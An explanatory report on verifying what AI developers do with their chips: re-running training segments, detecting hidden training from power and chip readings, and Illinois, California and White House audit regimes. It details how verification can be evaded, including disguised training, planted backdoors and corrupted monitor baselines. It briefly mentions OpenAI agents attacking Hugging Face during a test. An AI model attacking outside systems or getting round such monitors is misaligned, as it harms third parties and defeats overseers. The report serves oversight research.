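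One of the tests that need little computation measures how far the weights moved in each segment, since a sudden jump suggests that the developer spliced two runs together. Another uses the fact that a language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on, an advantage that gradually fades. If a checkpoint lacks this advantage on the data that supposedly came just before it, the developer probably made the checkpoint some other way.

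For the re-run segments, the verifier calculates

error = distance between the repeated and declared checkpoints ÷ average distance the weights moved in the segment

Each distance combines the differences in all the weights into a single number. If the weights moved 10 units in both versions and the two endpoints are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance, which it sets by repeating honest training several times.

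### Why the repeat never matches exactly

The tolerance is necessary because two runs on the same chips with the same data give slightly different weights. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of an addition can change its result. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because the 8 is large enough to round up.

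A GPU splits a large sum among many small processors and often adds their results in whatever order they finish. That order varies between runs, and so do the last digits of the total. Each step of training starts from the previous step's weights, so the differences build up. Re-running only a short segment from a declared checkpoint gives them fewer steps to do so.

Engineers can remove the variation, though this sometimes slows the computation. Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's own chips. For inference, they think exact repetition is feasible on ordinary hardware if the operator records its random choices, keeps the same groups of inputs together and uses whole-number arithmetic. Faults from causes such as cosmic rays are too rare to matter much. At the highest rate they cite, 30 per billion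 chip-hours, 100,000 chips would have about six faults in 90 days.

If honest repeats of a training run differ by 2%, a developer can hide any change that moves the weights by less than that. Even a tiny change is detectable when honest repeats match exactly.

### How well re-running works

Choi and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also tested the memory effect on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but Llama 3.1 405B is about 400 times the size of the largest Pythia model they tested.

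In one experiment, researchers secretly added data to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more as computer code. The memory test didn't detect this, because a verifier can't test data it doesn't know about. But the weights moved further than usual, and re-running the segment confirmed the deception. The researchers also caught a developer claiming to have used data that it had skipped.

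The low-compute tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, and re-running segments adds to that. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer falsified 100 of them. Re-running 22 at random gives a 90% chance of including at least one falsified segment and uses another 2.2% of the original training compute. If the developer falsified only ten, the chance drops to 20%.

For a 90-day run on 100,000 H100s, the two computing requirements total about 315,000 chip-days. A verifier with 10,000 chips would need about a month. If chips rent for $2 an hour, this would cost about $15 million, far less than the $432 million for the run itself. Still, few regulators have 10,000 advanced chips, and the verifier's hardware would have to be similar enough to the developer's to reproduce its results.

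Some forms of cheating would go undetected. A developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments, or make small changes to the weights that plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. It might also disguise the effect of undeclared data by lowering the *learning rate*, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Baker and colleagues add that the developer could write deceptive training code, for example code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data.

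Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap, because the model generates its own training material as it goes. The developer therefore cannot fix the order of the data in advance, and Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply. A verifier could still re-run a sample of the model's attempts to check that the model produced them. But reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the progress in AI, would lack the best protection against a fabricated training history.

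A run could also pass all these checks and still produce a dangerous model, because re-running segments confirms only that particular data and code led to particular weights.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips

After confirming the declared runs, the verifier has to find out whether they explain everything the chips did. One of the three methods that Baker and colleagues describe converts declared operations back into chip time:

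chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak speed × assumed utilisation × 3,600)

Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours. At 35% utilisation, the chips perform 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, and an honest operator declares them all. If the verifier thinks a competent operator should reach 40% utilisation, the declaration accounts for only 189 million chip-hours. The other 27 million, an eighth of the total, look suspicious even though the operator has hidden nothing.

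The opposite mistake is worse because it hides real computation. If the verifier assumes 35% utilisation but the operator has reached 40% without disclosing it, the same declaration appears to account for every chip-hour. The operator actually has 27 million chip-hours left over, enough for another 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier assume the highest realistic utilisation and help honest operators reach it. Of their other two methods, one estimates operations from power use, and the other compares each chip's readings over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. Experiments still need to establish how accurate such readings are in practice.

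Suppose better measurements reduce the margin of error to 5%. The work that could still go unexplained in 90 days depends on the size of the fleet:

| | 100,000 H100s | 1.74 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations at 35% utilisation | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Unexplained at a 5% margin | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips that could do that much work | 5,000 | 87,000 |
| Margin needed to keep the gap below 10²⁵ | 3.7% | 0.2% |
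| Margin needed to keep the gap below 10²⁶ | 37% | 2.1% |

For the smaller fleet, the gap is slightly above the EU's threshold and far below the one in California and New York. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, the gap is more than twice the California and New York threshold and about as large as the estimate for GPT-4.5's final training run. A verifier could therefore account for 95% of OpenAI's compute and still miss a flagship model's final training run.

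The problem grows as companies add chips. If a company triples its computing power in a year, as OpenAI roughly did in 2024 and 2025, the verifier has to cut its margin of error to a third to keep the gap the same size. Better algorithms also let a cheat do more with the same gap. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chip suit situations where a small undeclared share is tolerable, probably the early years of an agreement. They also suggest that verifiers could check only projects with hundreds of thousands of chips.

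Checking each data centre separately would help somewhat, because a cheat would find it awkward to train one model on small parts of many data centres. Reinforcement learning makes such training easier, since separate sites can generate attempts and send back the results. The verifier can't assume that the total across sites is more accurate, because although honest errors partly cancel out, a cheat could hide 5% at every site.

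### Prototypes and location checks

Progress on the hardware has been slow. Ansari, writing in April 2026, says on-chip meters for counting operations still need basic research and development, and cites an earlier finding that no working prototype existed. He reports an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. A programme that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034.

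Designers disagree about where to put such a meter. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the AI chip, so that an attacker would have to disable them all. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no single casing could protect them. Another proposal would put one *guarantee processor* in a sealed enclosure, where it would monitor all the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect, but security would depend entirely on it, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

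Other parts are closer to use. Baker and colleagues mention a limited, open-source version of certificates that record how a model was made. Nvidia and several other chip designers have released or announced versions of *Confidential Computing*, which lets one party run a program on another's data without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute tried some of these in a pilot safety evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Research on guarantee processors received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, which is as much as Microsoft spent on capital expenditure every 12 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

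Location checks address hidden data centres. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem nearer only by stealing the key or placing the signing hardware somewhere else.

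In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to stop the smuggling of AI chips, mainly to China. The bill as introduced gave the Commerce Department 180 days from passage to require location checks on export-controlled chips, and obliged exporters to report diverted chips. These measures would help show where exported chips are, but not what they compute, and would add little to what regulators know about data centres in Texas or Tennessee.

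Baker and colleagues would also track chips from factory to destruction by inspecting random samples and perhaps using cameras and identification marks that are hard to fake. Chips that companies have already installed are harder to track because nobody has kept tracking records for them.

### Secrets, power and cost

AI companies' most obvious worry is theft, because a training transcript contains a developer's data, code and weights, which are most of what a competitor would want to steal. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep this material safe. Baker and colleagues propose a separate cluster guarded by both sides, where the verifier controls the machines and the operator controls what leaves the building. The verifier might receive only a pass or fail result.

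However, strict secrecy makes an investigation less flexible. The researchers who studied OpenAI's rogue agents noticed gaps in the first set of transcripts and got a fuller set by asking. A fixed test with one answer would not have allowed that request. Baker and colleagues suggest letting isolated human auditors design new tests as they go, or eventually letting AI auditors do so if the parties can wipe their memory. They acknowledge that human auditors would carry some information out, and that AI auditors may not be reliable enough.

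Verification could also concentrate power. If chips need regular permission to keep working, whoever grants it can shut down a rival. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement, or let the verifier see each permission without being able to refuse it. These safeguards help only while the parties stay independent of one another. A regulator that wants to avoid the risk altogether can choose meters and inspections, which can reveal a violation but can't switch anything off.

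The paper answers concerns about cost mainly by starting with layers that rely on people, which need no new chips, and layers that add simple sensors to existing hardware. These layers also have the least certain results. For the unproven hardware, the paper proposes pilot projects and then attempts to break each system before anyone relies on it.

They also argue that several layers together would be hard to defeat, but this depends on how independently the layers fail. If each of six layers misses half of all violations and they fail independently, only one violation in 64 goes undetected. But taps and sensors may rely on the same trusted cluster, and a loyal team that fools an interviewer will not produce a whistleblower either. If the three technical layers fail together, and so do the three that depend on people and spies, one violation in four goes undetected.

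A regulator that audits American companies could manage with much less, because it doesn't have to assume that Nvidia and the cloud companies are helping to deceive it. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chip-hours each customer used and on which hardware, and Ansari considers them usable for monitoring today. But they don't cover developers that own their chips, and each provider's records give only a partial view of a customer that uses several. The H100 also has built-in counters that track operations, memory use and power. Adapting them would be the cheapest form of on-chip metering, but Ansari thinks it would be the easiest to cheat, because the counters are meant for finding faults and an operator can access them through the chip's own software.

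## Detecting training from power use and chip readings

A verifier that can't count every operation may still be able to tell whether a site is training a model at all. That is enough to check some claims, such as Musk's statement that the Spam building at Colossus 2 will run models and not train them. In 2026 researchers published four tests of whether electrical measurements or chip readings could check such a claim. One used simulated power data and three used real chips. All four detected nearly all undisguised training, but none monitored a whole working data centre.

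### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step on the same model. Each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then stop to exchange results, update the weights and start again. They all wait for the slowest one, so power use rises and falls across the whole cluster at the same time.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a mathematical model of this pattern from published measurements. In their model, a cycle lasts about a second, the computing phase takes up 55% to 80% of it, and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. A single chip's power can fall further, by about 80% for an H100 according to *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a design for steadier power supplies.

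Power use during inference also fluctuates, but the chips don't rise and fall together, because servers add and remove requests all the time. This difference between training and inference grows with the size of the cluster. The total power use of 10,000 chips swings 10,000 times as much as that of one chip if they fluctuate together, but typically only √10,000, or 100, times as much if they fluctuate independently, because most of the ups and downs cancel.

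Electricity companies already watch for these rhythms, which can disturb the grid. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) describes swings of tens of megawatts that repeat every one to 20 seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports a cycle of about 2.5 seconds in a year of grid recordings by the Virginia utility Dominion. The recordings showed that the cycle came from data-centre workloads, although it had first looked like a grid stability problem.

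### Following a rhythm that drifts

The obvious test is to look for a strong signal at one fixed frequency. It works badly because the rhythm drifts. An overheating chip or a congested network link slows every step of the run, sometimes for hours. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

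1. A meter reads the site's power 20 times a second for five minutes.
2. The software cuts the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
3. In each frame it measures how strongly the power swings at 23 frequencies, from about one cycle every three seconds to 1.7 cycles a second. It compares each with the middle value for that frame, on a logarithmic scale.
4. It picks one frequency per frame so that the resulting path through all 36 frames has the highest possible score.

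The score rewards strong signals and penalises jumps:

score = (total signal strength along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

Suppose the path has reached a frequency whose strength is 0.5 in the next frame, while the frequency beside it has a strength of 2.5. Staying at the same frequency would add 0.5, and moving one step would add 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the path moves. This way, it can follow a slow drift. Inference produces strong signals at scattered frequencies, and a path that jumped between them would lose most of what it gained.

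The detector reports training when the score passes a threshold that only 1% of simulated inference sites reach. In tests on 200 simulated training sites at each level of drift, it caught every run with mild or moderate drift and 96% of those with the greatest drift. A fixed-frequency test caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter can be fairly simple, but it needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When Kimpson and colleagues averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because the rise and fall in power during a typical cycle then cancel out.

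The simulation is the main reason for caution. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but its model of inference was devised for the paper and has not been compared with recordings from real servers. The 1% false-alarm rate depends entirely on the inference model. If real inference is more regular than simulated inference, honest sites will set off more alarms.

### Three false alarms a day

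Even a true 1% rate is too high for a detector that never stops. A day contains 24 × 12 = 288 five-minute windows, so an honest site produces

288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9 false alarms a day for each meter.

The chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 6%. With one meter at each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's dataset, inspectors would face about 285 false alarms a day.

The solution is to judge a whole run, not a single window. If false alarms are independent of each other, an honest site will have ten or more in a day less than once in 1,000 days. A site that trains openly all day will have at least 276. Kimpson and colleagues also designed a test that a verifier can stop at any time. It turns each window into a number:

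evidence = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

Here p is the share of known honest windows that score at least as high as the new one. An ordinary window, with a p of about 0.5, gives 0.71. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 honest ones gives about 35. The test multiplies these numbers as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Ordinary windows shrink the product, but two in a row that score higher than all the honest ones take it from 1 to about 1,250. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, the test raised three false alarms.

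Pooling also helps against operators who try to hide training. The most effective disguise in the study hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. Most of the other 13% would have escaped this test however long the verifier watched.

In a small experiment, a model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more compute to reach the same result when its training was hidden with the best disguise. If the same overhead applied to a 90-day, $432 million run on 100,000 H100s, the disguise would add about $400 million to the cost. But if better algorithms still halve the compute needed every eight months or so, the developer could save that amount by waiting about eight months. A company racing its competitors might find the price too high, but a government might well pay it.

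Pooling evidence can't correct an error that repeats. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several loads that resemble training, including a power controller that switches on and off, a repetitive program unrelated to AI, and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Three classifiers misclassified each of these as training at least 97% of the time. A controller like that would trigger false detections all day, and pooling them would make the evidence of training look overwhelming. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each site's known regular patterns, which would require access to its equipment. AI developers also routinely run new models on thousands of test questions in bulk, which may produce a regular cycle too.

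### Readings from inside the chip

Nvidia's GPUs continuously report their own power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. They made 1,404 runs:

- 867 of training, of which they had disguised 421
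- 352 of inference
- 185 of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing

They then trained a classifier that combines the outputs of 400 decision trees to predict whether a chip is training. It was right 98.2% of the time, partly because training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, and so uses more energy. Even when the researchers left one GPU model out of the training data, the classifier was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work run on that GPU.

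The researchers alternated between improving the disguises and improving the classifier for five rounds. In the last round, the designers of the disguises could study the classifier's inner workings. Detection rates for those disguises ranged from 43% to 87% when they were new to the classifier. For disguised runs on several GPUs, detection rates were at least 99.6%. That is encouraging because every large training run needs many GPUs, although no test used more than eight.

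The classifier was 98.2% accurate, but most of its alarms could be false in an inspection where training is rare. In the experiment, most of the runs were training, and the false-alarm rate was 3.06%. Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 windows from customers who say they only run models, and 100 of those windows contain hidden training. The classifier would catch about 99 of them. It would also flag about 303 of the 9,900 windows without training, so about three in four alarms would be false.

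A more basic problem is that the operator controls the software that the readings pass through. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if the chip protects the readings, signs them before sending them to the verifier, and guards the monitoring program. Nobody has yet built a complete system that does all this. A cloud company checking its customers is in a better position because it controls the machines.

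### Probes on the power cable

A verifier that uses its own sensor does not have to rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, the successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen.

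The probe can detect when the chip updates the weights. The update uses less power than the calculations around it, so it leaves a short dip in power use that inference lacks. The researchers also made 680 recordings of disguised training. They caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises. They caught 48% to 88% under the fourth, but a second test that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

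Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of training. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, in 62 runs with a small language model. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor checks overlapping five-second windows and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows look unfamiliar.

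On a day set aside for testing, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, though in 47 of them an alarm was already on when the training began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The other 28 or so minutes of text generation caused no alarms, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate of six false alarms an hour.

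| | What the verifier reads | Data | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | Simulated | At least 96% of windows with training caught | 27% of windows, but 87% of runs within a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from each chip | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 1,610 recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with a second test |
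| Kimpson | Current into one chip | 62 runs on one H200 | All 188 hidden episodes caught | At least 99.9% of windows caught |

Each study used its own disguises, so the last column doesn't show which method is best. Kimpson left out the kind of disguise that had worked best against the two earlier classifiers, and none of his disguises adapted to his monitor.

### Why the baseline has to be honest

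The accuracy of Kimpson's monitor depends on the recordings it learns from. When he tested it with an incomplete baseline that contained only text generation, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. False alarms this frequent make the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice them.

In another version, the baseline was inconsistent because idle time was used to set the alarm threshold, but the monitor had not been trained to recognise idle time. This made the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and never raised an alarm on declared work. The verifier could not have distinguished it from a working monitor at an honest site. Hidden training in the baseline recordings can have the same effect.

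Kimpson therefore wants the verifier to witness the recordings and spread them over several days. A baseline taken from a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The verifier should also run some known training occasionally to check that the monitor flags it. The broken monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so one check would have exposed it. A monitor with a subtler fault could pass that check and still miss disguised training, which looks more like inference than ordinary training does.

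Recording a baseline is manageable for one small model with three kinds of declared work. A company like Anthropic, which treats its chips as one shared pool for customers and research, would have to record every model and every type of job, and repeat the work whenever something changed. Kimpson did not measure how the effort grows as models and job types are added.

An existing classifier wouldn't necessarily save that work. Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, on the same type of chip. One, which was trained to recognise disguises, flagged every window in which the chip was reading prompts, an ordinary part of serving customers. The other, which wasn't, flagged only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed the hardest of his disguised runs.

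### From one chip to a data centre

At a real site, complying with the utility's limits may hide the rhythm in power use. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, limits swings at a site's grid connection to 10 megawatts at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. A site that draws 500 megawatts and drops by 30% at every exchange would swing by 150 megawatts, so it would have to smooth out most of the rhythm to comply, which batteries and filters can do. The *EasyRider* power supply spreads changes that take milliseconds over 30 seconds or more.

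The verifier would then have to put its meters between the smoothing equipment and the chips. If the equipment sits inside the racks, each rack would need its own meter. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 1,400 racks. At 2.9 false alarms a day each, the meters would produce about 4,000 a day before pooling. Probes on individual chips would be even more numerous. Companies might also object to them because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, researchers have used similar signals to work out the structure and even the weights of a model.

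Some large runs may also be too slow for the detector as tested. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, with about 16 million tokens in each step for most of the run. At 40% utilisation, one step took

(6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁶)) ÷ (16,384 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40) ≈ 6 seconds.

Kimpson and colleagues searched for rhythms that repeat about every three seconds or less. Their detector might still pick up faster rhythms within each step, and a verifier could search for slower ones by using longer frames. But they haven't tested the detector on runs like this.

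Another gap in the evidence is sites that run several kinds of work at once. In the main simulations, one training run or one inference service took 90% of the computing power. The researchers also cut the training run's share to as little as 20% and still detected every run, but they gave the freed power to other training jobs, not to customers. In a separate simulation, three classifiers detected every run that made up half of a meter's load. A site that uses a tenth of its power for training and the rest to serve millions of users would be a much harder test.

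### Reinforcement learning looks mostly like inference

Reinforcement learning fits these methods worst. When a model generates ten attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the best one, generating takes 20 of every 26 operations, and it uses the chips less efficiently than training does. If utilisation is 10% for generating and 35% for training, the shares of chip time are

- generating: 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 units, or 92%
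- training: 6 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 17 units, or 8%

The chips would be doing inference 92% of the time, and a monitor that has learned to treat inference as permitted work should accept it. None of the three experiments on real chips lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. The training part might still reveal the run, especially if it has its own chips and the verifier has sensors on them. With a meter for the whole site, the verifier would have to detect a weak rhythm under a lot of irregular activity.

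Kimpson and colleagues limit their claims to training in which all the chips work in sync. They also simulated one run that was less regular, and their classifiers detected it in 47% to 100% of recordings, depending on the classifier.

### What a detected run leaves unknown

The power signal can't show how large a run is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much computation could go undetected in a power reading on Nvidia's A100 chips. The energy per operation varies with the number format and the data, so the same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of computation. In the worst case, the hidden computation could equal 116% of what the chips could do at peak speed in the declared number format. The figure exceeds 100% because some other formats are faster.

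With the most access the researchers considered, including the ability to re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. If that also held for 100,000 H100s over 90 days, the unexplained work could reach

0.059 × 100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A verifier could therefore be sure that a site was training something and still not know whether the run had passed a legal threshold.

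Where some training is allowed, detecting training reveals little about whether a developer is keeping its commitments. OpenAI's two-week pause covered only some of its training, so a meter that detected training during the pause could not have shown whether the company was keeping its promise. Kimpson's monitor could in principle learn to recognise permitted training runs too, but he tested it only with inference and idle time as the declared work. An alarm means that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an honest mistake. He compares alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to an investigation before any accusation.

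Auditors also can't tell from these readings what data a run used, what the model learned or who can copy its weights. Even if they correctly find that a site is only doing inference, that doesn't prove it is safe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, when the models were being run rather than trained.

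## Safety audits in Illinois law and in company pledges

A safety audit can examine whether a developer tested a model properly and who in the company had the authority to stop it, which a power meter can't show. Illinois became the first American state to require such an audit on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but neither made them hire an outsider to check compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The Illinois law requires the auditor to verify a good deal, but it doesn't mention an account of the developer's compute.

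### What the Illinois act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. As in California, operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

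The duty to hire an auditor begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law takes effect a year earlier. The main duty that auditors will check also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that week would have almost nothing to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

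The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, under which a developer must:

- publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, meaning its procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk
- publish a transparency report with each new model, including a summary of the risk assessments
- send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
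- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

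Developers write much of the standard they are audited against. The act lists ten subjects a framework must address, but each company decides at what point a model's abilities become dangerous. A company with a vague framework could pass its audit more easily than one that had made precise promises. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different section of the act, so the auditor examines it only as far as the framework covers it.

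The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why.

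A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more, so the first fine could cost a company no more than the audit. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger reason to comply.

### What the auditor may see

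The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The act does not specifically mention training logs or compute records, so an auditor's access to them depends on what counts as necessary.

The framework has to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it, and the protection of unreleased weights. An auditor could hardly check those parts without information about unreleased models, but that might mean reading the company's risk assessments rather than running the models.

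An auditor would need training logs if the framework made a promise about training, such as pausing when a model reached a certain score. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the audit concerns its decisions to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and that training logs don't record those decisions.

The best argument for giving auditors access to compute records is that the framework applies to all of a developer's frontier models, and an auditor can't confirm that a list of those models is complete without knowing what the chips were used for. A developer could reply that its obligations concern the models it has identified, and that searching for others is a separate task. The act doesn't name anyone to settle such a dispute quickly. It also doesn't list refusing access as a violation, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the records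 didn't meet the law's requirements.

### California regulates the auditors

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026 but does not require any developer to hire one. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to show technical expertise, describe their methods and manage conflicts of interest. They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove a verifier.

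The law gives a designated verifier no right to inspect a developer. Each verifier reports annually on its own methods and funding, not on the companies it examines. Developers have one incentive to volunteer for an audit, because a court may treat an audit that follows a recognised standard as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have created a commission and included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" in its definition of an audit. The enacted definition covers only internal controls and systems needed for compliance with state law.

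The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists a ban on auditors seeking a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the summary no longer includes that restriction. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements, which should make it easier for the big accounting firms to enter the market.

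The Illinois audits are due to start a year before California's register opens, and Illinois has no register of its own. It requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", and the developer that hires them is the first to judge whether they have it.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its name uses the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight that a company developing frontier models should have:

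1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord explicitly covers training, an earlier stage than most of the Illinois act addresses. But the auditor assesses controls that the company has designed, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or set testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

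Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign it. Their companies rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, so their billing records could help an auditor check either developer's account of its training.

| | Illinois act | California's two laws | White House Accord |
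|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | Nobody | Nobody by law, but six companies promised to |
| Standard | The act and the developer's own framework | Still to be developed | Whether the company's controls work |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary" | No right of access | Left to the companies |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The company |
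| Who sees the result | The public and the state, with redactions | The audited company | A committee of the company's board |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could ask about a training run in the week it started, while an annual auditor might hear of it a year later. How useful this is will depend on the terms of access. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents in summer 2026 got fuller records because they were there to ask, but their terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards. An embedded evaluator without the right to see job records could account for the compute no better than a visitor could.

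In September 2026, OpenAI called for *safety cases* before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. The Illinois act ties its reviews to the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, so requiring a safety case before training would move the check earlier. If the safety case stated how many chips and operations the training run would use, an auditor could later compare those figures with the company's records. It would not help an auditor find a run for which nobody had written a safety case.

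### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can end in a favourable opinion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every report to state an *AI Assurance Level* (AAL), which shows how thoroughly the auditor investigated and what they accepted without checking.

| Level | Length | Evidence about compute and training | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
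|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements | Undisclosed systems and runs, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records, samples of training logs | Undisclosed runs, sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and compute accounting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
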